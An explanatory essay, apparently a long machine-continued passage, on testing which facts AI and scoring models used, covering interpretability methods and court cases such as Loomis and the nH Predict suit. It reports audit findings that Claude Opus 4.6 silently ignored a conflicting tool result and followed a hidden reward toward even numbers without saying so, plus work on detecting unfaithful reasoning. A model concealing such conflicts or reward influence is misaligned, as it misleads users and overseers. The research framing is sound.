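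A replacement that restores nothing is harder to interpret, because the effect may need activity at two places at once. The reverse replacement, from the neutral run into the run with the hardship letter, can miss an effect that travels by two routes when either route alone is enough to produce it, as with the two default records. Combining activity from two runs can also create an internal state that the model would never reach on its own.

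Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they studied how Anthropic's Claude models write rhymes (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). Given a first line ending in "grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to plan the rhyme "rabbit" before it began the second line. The researchers replaced the original activation with one they had constructed to represent "mouse" (by a method described below). This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in the older Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning. In Opus 4.6, adding the difference between the "mouse" and "rabbit" activations to the original worked about half the time. Someone who had tried only the replacement might have wrongly concluded that Opus 4.6 did not plan its rhyme.

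### Removing race from a hiring model

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, removed a learned feature from language models that were screening job applicants whose CVs signalled different races and sexes. In simple tests with an instruction not to discriminate, the models treated the groups much alike. Adding realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or a demand to accept only the top 10% of candidates, produced gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men. The models' written reasoning did not reveal these gaps.

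Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations of several open-weight models. From a separate set of invented texts, they calculated the average activations for each group and took the difference as the direction for race or sex. They also found the point halfway between the two groups along that direction. While a model read a CV, they moved its activations to the halfway point:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

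Here v is the original activation, u is the direction (with length 1), v·u is the activation's position along that direction, and b is halfway between the two groups' average positions. If the groups average 2 and 6, b is 4, and an activation at 5.5 moves back by 1.5. The parts of the activation at right angles to u stay the same. The method uses the halfway point because setting the position to zero damaged some models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers.

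After the edit, the gaps were typically under 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. Karvonen and Marks don't give a single figure for the share of the bias that the edit removed, but the largest gap in their main comparison of four models fell from 11 points to below 2.5, a reduction of at least 77%.

The edit can also help when a model may be using a proxy for race. In another test, the CVs did not state race but listed membership in an alumni network from either a historically Black college or a mostly white one. The colleges also differ in prestige and other ways, so changing the college in the input could not show that race was responsible. Removing the race direction, which came from texts unrelated to these colleges, significantly reduced the gap between the two groups of CVs. This is decent evidence that the models were responding to race, although the direction may also encode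 traits correlated with race.

The method left up to 2.5 points unexplained, possibly because some information about race did not lie along the direction. It also lowered scores on a general knowledge test, by less than 0.5% in two models and by 1–3.7% in the Gemma-3 models. The published figures are averages, so to learn about her case, a rejected applicant would need someone to run her CV with and without the edit.

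Results for one model may not hold for the next. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models by changing the applications they received. OpenAI's 2023 model favoured white candidates by 2.12 percentage points and its 2024 model favoured Black candidates by 0.61, while its 2026 model showed no racial gap.

### Tracing a circuit

Patching and feature removal require the investigator to guess where to look. An attribution graph instead maps how information flows from the input to one particular output. A circuit is the part of the graph that carries out a given task.

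The original network is too tangled to map directly, so *Circuit Tracing* replaces parts of it with a more interpretable component trained to imitate them. This component describes the network's activity as a set of features, only a few of which are active at once. A person or another model names each feature by looking for what the texts that activate it have in common. A graph then links the input to the features and the features to the output. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) calculates the strength of each link by multiplying the first feature's activity by its influence on the next. For example, a feature with activity 3 and influence −0.4 contributes −1.2.

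One graph from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 concerns whether the model used a tool's result. A user told the model to calculate a sum with a software tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. Anyone who checked the log would have seen that the model called the tool and received a result, and might have assumed that the answer came from the tool.

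Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' graph suggests that the tool's result did contribute to the model's calculation, but that the model's own answer outweighed it. The graph contained a feature for "ends in 92", from the tool's result, and a stronger one for "ends in 91", from an answer the model had worked out while reading the question.

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, which may differ from the original. It also treats attention as fixed, according to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025). Attention determines which earlier tokens the model draws on, so the graph could show that Opus 4.6 drew more on its own answer than on the tool's answer, but not why it did so.

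Researchers can check a graph by removing features from the original model and seeing whether the output changes as the graph predicts. *DifFRACT* (2026) did this for two image generators. The median correlation between the predicted and measured rankings was 0.64 for one and 0.57 for the other, where 1 is perfect agreement. Each graph took 46 or 23 minutes on average, depending on the generator. Feature names also need checking, because *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) warns that a name that fits well may fail when the data change.

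### Putting internal states into words

Some newer methods describe activations in ordinary English. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. An investigator could ask the trained model whether the activations refer to a pension deficit, but the question itself may prompt it to guess.

Natural language autoencoders avoid this by working without a question. One language model, the verbalizer, writes a description of an activation. A second model, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Nobody can check directly whether a description is right, as Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains, so training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. The usual measure is

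fraction of variance explained = 1 − (error of the reconstruction / error of always guessing the average activation)

with both errors squared and averaged. The autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated scored between 0.6 and 0.8. They made the "mouse" activation in this way, by changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description and giving it to the reconstructor.

A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared descriptions from four published autoencoders with the text the model had been reading. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by that text. One description gave three wrong names for a performer whose real name was in the text. But a separate model that saw only the descriptions could pick the text's true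 continuation out of ten options at least 96% of the time. The descriptions therefore contain a lot of real information mixed with invented detail. Some of the unsupported claims may be things the model inferred, because the test compared them with the text and not with the model's calculation.

Lek and colleagues also trained their own autoencoders and found that false claims became more common as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate stayed roughly constant. They advise reading descriptions for general themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens.

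Even an accurate description may only repeat the input. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) compared two earlier verbalization methods with a language model given the original text but no activations. With Llama 3.1, the better method and the text-only model each answered 64% of questions correctly. With Ministral, the text-only model did better, by 68% to 61%. Verbalizers can also add facts from their own training. So if a description of the board's model mentions a pension deficit, it may show only that the actuary's letter was in the input, which a good log would already have shown.

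Researchers try to rule this out with facts that the text does not state. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether descriptions reveal the native language of people who wrote essays in English. It also asks the original model directly, in 32 wordings, to check that this information is not readily available in other ways. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses models trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. A verbalizer that names the word can't have copied it from the text, though it might have guessed it from the hints.

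None of this shows that the fact affected the output. To test for such an effect, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but included in its instructions a line of code that rewarded even numbers. The model nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. They then changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description of its activations, converted the change into activations and added it to the model's own. The model then gave odd answers more often than after a random change of the same kind. This is good evidence that the reward influenced the answers in that test, but the behaviour was fragile, and they could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

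Investigators might also want to know whether a model's written reasoning matches its computation. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this called VERITAS. It translates the activations at each layer into words that the model is inclined to write, and tracks how these change as the reasoning proceeds. A classifier then judges whether the reasoning is faithful. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on faithful and unfaithful texts, was 0.749 with one model and 0.737 with another, where guessing gives 0.5. On the hardest dataset, a set of biomedical questions, it was 0.64 and 0.62.

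These scores are too low for the classifier to settle a dispute. Suppose 100 of 1,000 reasoning texts are unfaithful and the classifier is right 75% of the time on both faithful and unfaithful texts. It flags 75 unfaithful texts but also 225 faithful ones, so three in four of its flags are wrong. Wang and colleagues also took the activations from models that reread finished reasoning, much of which other models had written. Their results therefore don't show how well the method works on the activations that produced the reasoning.

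A description that doesn't mention a fact is weak evidence that the model didn't use it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation represents from what an oracle can put into words. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) cites a study in which about half of an oracle's free-text answers were too vague to test.

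The computation required also limits these methods. An autoencoder generates about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens. The board's file has 100,000, so an investigator would have to choose a few places, such as the end of the actuary's letter and the start of the summary's section on risks. If the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the guarantee, the investigator would have good reason to remove it from the file and run the model again.

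### Models that can be read from the start

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes. She pointed out that a separate explanation cannot match a black box completely, because if it did, it could replace the black box. So it must be wrong somewhere, and people relying on it may not know where. She also disputed that readable models are generally less accurate, particularly when the inputs are meaningful facts in a table, such as income and past defaults.

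Three common kinds of model are meant to be readable:

- A *scorecard* gives a fixed number of points for each fact and adds them up.
- An *additive model* gives each input its own curve and adds up the values: score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … The curve for age, for example, might rise until 40 and then level off.
- A *concept-based model* first scores concepts that people understand, such as fluid around the lungs in an X-ray, and then bases its decision on those scores.

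With a scorecard or an additive model, anyone who has the formula and the inputs can calculate exactly how changing one input would alter the score, without a probe or a separate explanation.

The main reply to Rudin is that readability can cost accuracy. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, compared several kinds of model on tables of data about subjects such as heart disease, diabetes and spam. They used the AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one:

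| Model | AUC | Pairs ranked wrongly per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Black box (average of four kinds) | 0.917 | 83 |
| Additive model with curves | 0.900 | 100 |
| Linear model | 0.883 | 117 |

The additive model therefore ranked about 20% more pairs wrongly than the black boxes did. Whether that is acceptable depends on the decision. A lender might accept the extra errors in return for reasons it can verify, while a hospital might not if they meant missed diagnoses. The averages are also a poor guide to any particular use. Selbæk and Hammer left out a well-known set of credit data because most of its columns had only two values, so the comparison doesn't measure how much accuracy lenders would lose by using a readable model.

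A second reply, from Selbæk and Hammer, is that explanations of black boxes may already be good enough. They turned SHAP attributions into a curve for each input, and the sum of the curves predicted outcomes with an AUC of 0.895, almost as well as the additive model. They conclude that a black box with explanations keeps its accuracy and shows nearly as much as a readable model would. They add that this doesn't settle the debate, which also concerns people's ability to audit and contest decisions.

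For verifying what a model used, though, how closely the explanation follows the black box matters more. The SHAP curves accounted for only about 80% of the variation in the black boxes' predictions. An applicant can't tell whether her refusal depended on the other 20%, which includes the effects of combinations of inputs. An additive model's curves are the model itself, so they account for its predictions completely. Rudin's argument is therefore stronger on verification than on accuracy, at least on the data Selbæk and Hammer tested.

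### What a readable formula can still hide

Making a model readable can change its decisions. The original loan formula deducts the same 30 points for one default record or two, but in a scorecard each record must have its own points. The lender might therefore use the linear fit from the LIME example, which starts at 62.5 points, subtracts 15 for each record and adds 5 for a letter. An applicant with one default record and a letter scored 45 under the old formula, below the cutoff of 50. She now scores 52.5 and gets the loan, but without the letter she would score 47.5 and be refused. Her outcome now depends on the letter, which was impossible under the old formula.

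The lender could keep its original rule by adding a term for the combination of the two records. But a model with dozens of inputs has hundreds of pairs, and nobody could understand a formula with a term for each. The formula's length matters less to someone who wants to check whether the model used one fact, since she only has to find the terms that depend on it. She still has to recognise every input that records that fact.

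Correlated inputs make individual terms misleading. Suppose a lender has two figures for monthly income in thousands of dollars, *p* from the payslip and *s* from the bank statement, and they are nearly always equal. Training could produce any of these formulas, because they give almost the same scores to nearly everyone:

| Formula | Both figures are 3 | Payslip 3, bank statement 4 |
|---|---|---|
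| 10p | 30 | 30 |
| 5p + 5s | 30 | 35 |
| 20p − 10s | 30 | 20 |

In the third formula, the score rises when both income figures rise together, and falls only when the bank statement alone shows more. The formula accurately describes what the model does with each figure, but a reader who doesn't consider the two terms together might conclude that the lender penalises income. A formula also doesn't show whether an input such as postcode is a proxy for another fact.

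Another problem with concept-based models is leakage, where a concept's score carries information that its name does not suggest. Suppose a model scores "fluid around the lungs" from 0 to 1 and multiplies the score by 10 in its final formula. If scans with the same amount of fluid score 0.9 at one hospital and 0.7 at another, they add 9 points at the first and 7 at the second. The hospital has changed the result, but a doctor who reads the formula sees nothing unusual because both scores indicate fluid. Training rewards accurate diagnoses as well as accurate concepts, so it can encourage leakage if the hospital helps to predict the diagnosis.

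An investigator can look for leakage by training a probe to recover the hospital from the concept scores of patients with the same findings. She can also round each score to 0 or 1 before the final step, so that both scans add 10 points. If accuracy then falls, the model was using more than the presence or absence of each concept. But the extra information may be legitimate, such as the model's confidence that fluid was present.

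## Using the evidence in a dispute or review

Most tests of a model require something that the person with the complaint doesn't have. For example, a patient who suspects that her diagnosis depended on which hospital scanned her cannot train a probe to check, because she has neither the model's concept scores nor other patients' scans. Someone else has to supply the evidence, and it has to help her correct a fact, get a review or win a case.

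### Who can obtain what

The table shows what each party can usually get. Contracts and national laws vary, so some will get more or less.

| Who | What they can usually obtain | What they can test with it |
|---|---|---|
| Affected person | The decision, the stated reasons, their own personal data, perhaps a general description of the model | Whether the recorded facts are right, but rarely whether they made a difference |
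| Organisation using the model | The case file, the inputs it sent, the outputs it received, query access | Whether a fact was supplied, and whether changing it changes the output, if the old version still runs |
| Auditor | Whatever the contract allows, often query access and sometimes the weights | Influence across many cases, proxies, and internal states if the weights are available |
| Regulator | Documents and logs on request, source code in some cases | Much the same as an auditor, plus comparisons between different people's cases |
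| Court | Whatever a party requests and the judge considers relevant and proportionate, often with an expert's help | Potentially anything, but only if somebody asks for it and can pay an expert |

The first row is the weakest, and European courts have mostly not required companies to disclose more. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) describes cases in which people used data protection law to demand a company's source code or scoring formula. Courts generally held that companies did not have to give a person enough information to recalculate the score. A company could describe the kinds of data it used and the main factors, and withhold the exact parameters. According to Górski, an Amsterdam appeal court required only the weights that applied across all cases. Such weights can mislead an individual. Income might have half the weight in general, while one applicant's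 refusal depended on her credit history. The later ruling in CK's case requires more, because it covers the principles actually applied to her data.

The EU's AI Act lets market surveillance authorities demand source code for high-risk systems, but only when they need it to assess compliance and when testing and documents have proved insufficient. Testing first makes sense because running a model on altered inputs often reveals more than reading its code.

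### When the organisation that must explain lacks the records

A lender may owe an applicant an explanation while a software supplier holds the evidence. Piernot and Jankov (2026), in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, describe a typical decision as a chain of models, data sources, business rules and human interventions that several companies control. Firms that build an AI service into their own software often log its inputs and outputs but not the model version, the retrieved documents, the thresholds or any later processing of the output.

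Suppose a rented model gives a loan applicant 62 points in January, and the lender's software refuses her because its threshold is 65. By June the threshold is 60. The lender kept her score but not the January threshold, so its staff cannot tell why the software refused her. The model may be working correctly, and its supplier may know nothing about the threshold.

A lender can avoid much of this difficulty when it signs the contract. It can require the supplier to keep each version of the model available for as long as customers can complain, to rerun a disputed case on request, and to let an independent expert examine the model in confidence. The supplier has little reason to agree to these terms after a dispute has begun.

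### COMPAS in Wisconsin and New York

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two charges in Wisconsin after a drive-by shooting. Prosecutors said he had driven the car during the shooting, which he denied. The report prepared for his sentencing included high risk scores from COMPAS, and the judge cited them when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis objected that he could not challenge the scores' accuracy, because the developer kept the method secret, and that COMPAS took gender into account. He did not point to a particular wrong fact.

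Eric Loomis could check the answers and criminal history that went into his COMPAS scores, but not how COMPAS combined them. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court unanimously upheld his sentence. It found no violation of his rights because the sentencing judge had also relied on other, independent factors, according to ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*. The court also ruled that in later cases a score cannot justify a longer or shorter sentence and must come with warnings. Today's General Counsel's *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing* lists these warnings, including that the method is secret and that nobody had validated it in Wisconsin. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

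The formula might not have helped Loomis much. The court accepted that COMPAS took gender into account but held that Loomis had to show that the *judge* had relied on gender. The judge said that he would have passed the same sentence without COMPAS. An expert could rerun the software with a different gender to see whether the score changed, but that would not show whether gender had influenced the judge.

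In 2016, a New York parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez, who had a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation but a high COMPAS score. *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017), by the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler, describes his case. Rodríguez believed that his questionnaire contained a wrong answer to a question about disciplinary problems in prison. The company behind COMPAS treated the weight of each answer as proprietary, so he could not show how much this one had raised his score, and he could not persuade anyone to correct it. In 2017 he returned to the board with the same score and argued for release despite it. The board released him, so no court ruled on the answer.

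Rodríguez had established what information the software received and needed to know whether it mattered. Someone with access to COMPAS could have changed the disputed answer and run the software again. Giving him the two scores would have disclosed very little about the secret formula. A rule entitling people to one such rerun for each fact they credibly dispute would place little burden on developers. Developers might reasonably object to unlimited requests, though, because enough reruns would let a competitor reconstruct the formula.

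### Teachers in Houston

Houston's school district rated teachers partly with EVAAS, a statistical system that estimates a teacher's effect on pupils' test results. The software company SAS owned it and kept the code secret. The district used low EVAAS scores as grounds for ending teachers' contracts, and the teachers' union sued.

The teachers complained that they could not find out whether their scores were right. A data-entry mistake or a fault in the code could have caused someone to lose a job without anybody noticing the error. The district did not check the calculations itself, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores with the limited access that SAS allowed.

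EVAAS calculated teachers' scores together, so correcting one teacher's data could change everyone else's scores. The district did not promptly correct mistakes for that reason. The loan formula scores each applicant separately, which makes a rerun easy to interpret. With a relative score, a tester has to rerun the whole group, and the operator has to decide what to do about the other people whose results change.

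In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court rejected several of the union's claims but let the fair-procedure claim go to trial, because the teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores. The judge did not order SAS to publish its code. He reasoned that if a public employer cannot reconcile a secret method with fair procedure, the remedy is to stop using the method for employment decisions. The parties settled later that year, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers could not verify.

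Loomis and the teachers were both scored by methods protected as trade secrets. Loomis lost because the court treated the score as one factor among several and thought it was enough that he could check his own data. The teachers had more success because they could lose their jobs over the scores alone and could not check the calculation. Neither court found that any score was wrong.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

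Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). His family then paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died. His estate and other patients are suing the company over nH Predict, a tool from its subsidiary naviHealth that estimates how much care a patient will need by comparing them with similar past patients.

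The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) summarises the claim that UnitedHealth used the tool's estimate to decide coverage regardless of what each patient's own doctor recommended, and that staff had to follow the estimate or risk losing their jobs.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives a very different account, in which care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, use nH Predict to plan a patient's discharge and to help set dates for reviewing whether the care is still necessary. They can approve care, but only a physician can refuse it, after looking at the patient's records and without relying on the tool.

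Even if all of that is true, nH Predict could still affect who loses coverage by helping to set the date of the review. A patient reviewed on day 17 can lose coverage that day, while a patient reviewed on day 30 probably keeps it until then. The physician may never see the estimate, and the physician's notes would not reveal its effect on the timing. An investigator would have to compare the tool's estimates with the review dates and the dates on which coverage ended.

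The 2025 ruling dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. Two contract claims survived because the insurer had promised in its insurance documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The central question is who or what made them, so the patients may be able to win without showing how nH Predict weighed a doctor's advice.

In its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota granted the plaintiffs documents about how the tool works, what its designers wanted, whether they meant it to replace physicians' decisions, and how the company's AI Review Board oversaw it. The court refused them the tool's data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines, which it considered irrelevant to a contract claim. Without these, an expert will struggle to work out how the tool produced a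 particular patient's estimate.

But the documents may be better evidence on the contract claims than the code would be. The court also ordered the company to produce evaluation, pay and discipline records for the coordinators and physicians who make recommendations on this care. Potter reports that internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the days the tool projected. The target presumably applied to averages, since 1% of a 20-day stay is less than five hours. If staff had to meet it, the tool's estimates influenced coverage regardless of how the software worked.

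The court allowed documents from January 2017 onwards because a change in the company's practices could be evidence. It noted a Senate report's finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This comparison can't separate the tool's effect from naviHealth's, because naviHealth took over managing the care at the same time. A change in May 2023 may be more informative, because UnitedHealth states that coordinators then stopped using nH Predict for advance approvals while naviHealth continued to handle them. A sharp fall in refusals at that point would be stronger evidence that the tool had contributed to them, although other rules may have changed too.

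The widely repeated "90% error rate" also comes from the lawsuit. Potter explains that this is the share of *appealed* denials that patients got reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. On those figures, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Nobody knows how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong, because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. A reversal also doesn't show what the tool missed, since the reviewer may have seen newer records or judged the same records differently.

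No court has yet decided whether nH Predict caused anyone to lose coverage. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, denies the main allegations and notes that the court has not certified a class, so the patients cannot yet sue on behalf of everyone affected. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives them until 31 December 2026 to request certification. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, more than five years after Lokken's injury.

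### How people read explanations

Giving the right person an explanation helps only if they can notice what is wrong with it. Experiments on whether people can do this are fairly discouraging.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate the prices of New York flats with the help of a model. Some participants saw the model's formula, while others saw only its predictions. Those who saw a short formula were better at predicting the model's output but worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, such as overpricing an odd flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspect that the extra information overloaded them. A loan officer reviewing a file could likewise miss an unusual fact because the screen is full of correct numbers.

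Explanations can also make people accept bad advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with AI help. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether or not it was correct.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image models to rely on irrelevant signals and tested whether explanations revealed that reliance. The explanations were ineffective when the user did not know which signal to look for, particularly if the signal was hard to see, such as a slight blur. Some methods also pointed to a signal that the model did not use. Reviewers should therefore probably receive the complaint along with the explanation, so that they know what to look for.

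A 2026 study from University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin tested how people react when a decision goes against them. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release, describes the experiment. The researchers asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group received an explanation of how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation. All the measures used seven-point scales:

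| Measure | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

The researchers found that explanations raised trust mainly by making people feel respected. They see this as a way for courts to strengthen legitimacy, and they may well be right when the decision is sound. But the reported comparisons do not test whether people can tell a right explanation from a wrong one. A general account of how an AI works lowered the intention to appeal by 0.8 points, nearly as much as the more specific account did, even though it gives a person little reason to think the AI got the facts of her case right.

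Participants only imagined a case, and people with real money or liberty at stake may behave differently. If the effect is real, it could make errors harder to find. In the nH Predict figures, 18 of 20 appeals succeeded. If an explanation had persuaded half of those 20 patients not to appeal, about nine mistaken denials would have remained in place, and the company's record would have looked better. Anyone evaluating explanations should count how many wrong decisions people get corrected, as well as how satisfied they are. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) raises the related worry that explanations written for the public can be used to manipulate people.

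### Do technical explanations meet legal needs?

Górski calls the present arrangement a "regulatory fiction", in which firms formally comply by handing over information that people cannot act on. His evidence includes earlier studies in which lawyers looked at the output of LIME, SHAP and similar methods. The lawyers were used to facts, evidence and chains of argument, and did not know what to make of passages of text with some words highlighted.

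Górski proposes that a lender should *justify* a refusal by setting out the facts of the case and the legal and contractual rules, and showing how they lead to the result. A Polish judge who relies on an expert witness must still give reasons and cannot simply write that the expert decided. Górski argues that a bank relying on a credit score should have to do the same.

A review by Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber supports part of his complaint. It found that most academic work meant to connect explanation methods with the law fails to do so, according to *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) used a questionnaire and interviews to ask legal scholars about explanations from current methods. The results were mixed, and the researchers could not say that any one method complied with the GDPR. The scholars' judgements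 depended closely on whether an explanation would let people exercise their rights.

This last finding is also the best argument for the other side, because some technical explanations do let people exercise their rights. Górski himself mentions that an explanation can reveal that a model counts age against applicants, who could use this in court. Rodríguez needed to know what one answer had contributed to his score, rather than a well-argued justification for it. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) ranks methods by how well their properties match what the Act requires.

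A justification is also weak evidence of what a model used. Górski deliberately separates it from the process that produced the decision, so a bank could write a sensible, lawful justification for a refusal that the model reached in some other way. Lawyers would probably find the justification more convincing than a list of attributions, but that wouldn't make it more accurate. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) concerns a similar problem with models that classify the outcomes of human rights cases. If experts dislike the passages that a method picks out, the method may be wrong about the model, or the model may rely on passages that no lawyer would.

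A bank could give a loan applicant a justification she can follow and let an expert, regulator or judge test its factual claims. Suppose the bank tells her, "We took your hardship letter into account, but your defaults outweighed it." If that is true, removing the letter should lower her score, and removing both default records should get her the loan. Both predictions hold under the original loan formula. But if the software had failed to read her scanned letter, there would be no letter in the input to remove, and the bank's statement would be false, however reasonable it sounded.

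### Used, but with the wrong weight

A test can show that a model used a fact without showing whether the model gave it enough weight. Suppose a tool like nH Predict estimates a 17-day stay for a woman recovering from a broken hip, and her doctor's note that she cannot yet climb stairs raises the estimate to 19. An investigator removes the note, reruns the tool and gets 17 again. If her coverage ended on day 19 because of the estimate, the test shows that the tool received the note and that the note added two days of care, but not whether it should have added more.

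She may still be entitled to more. According to UnitedHealth's own court filing, Medicare pays for such a stay if, among other things, the patient needs daily skilled care that in practice only a nursing facility can provide. The tool estimates how long similar patients stayed, not whether she meets that requirement. A patient may not qualify on day 15 if she can get the same therapy at home, but may qualify on day 30 if she can't. Rerunning the tool won't show which is true of her, even if its estimate is perfectly accurate.

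Sometimes the standard is precise enough to compare with a test result. If the insurer's written policy was to give at least seven extra days to patients who cannot climb stairs, a test showing that the note added only two days would be strong evidence of a breach. Most standards are vaguer. Directors and public officials have wide discretion over how much weight to give a fact, and the court in *Loomis* set only a rough upper limit: judges may consider a score but may not let it determine the sentence. In such cases, a reviewer can use the test to find out how much the fact counted, but still has to judge whether that was acceptable.

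A person who mainly wants a different decision can sometimes get one without investigating the model. A Medicare patient can appeal a refusal of care to an independent organisation and win on her medical records, without proving anything about nH Predict. Proof about the tool matters more to people who want compensation or want the insurer to change its practice. The patients in the Minnesota case allege that when someone won an appeal, UnitedHealth immediately issued another denial, so the patient had to start again.
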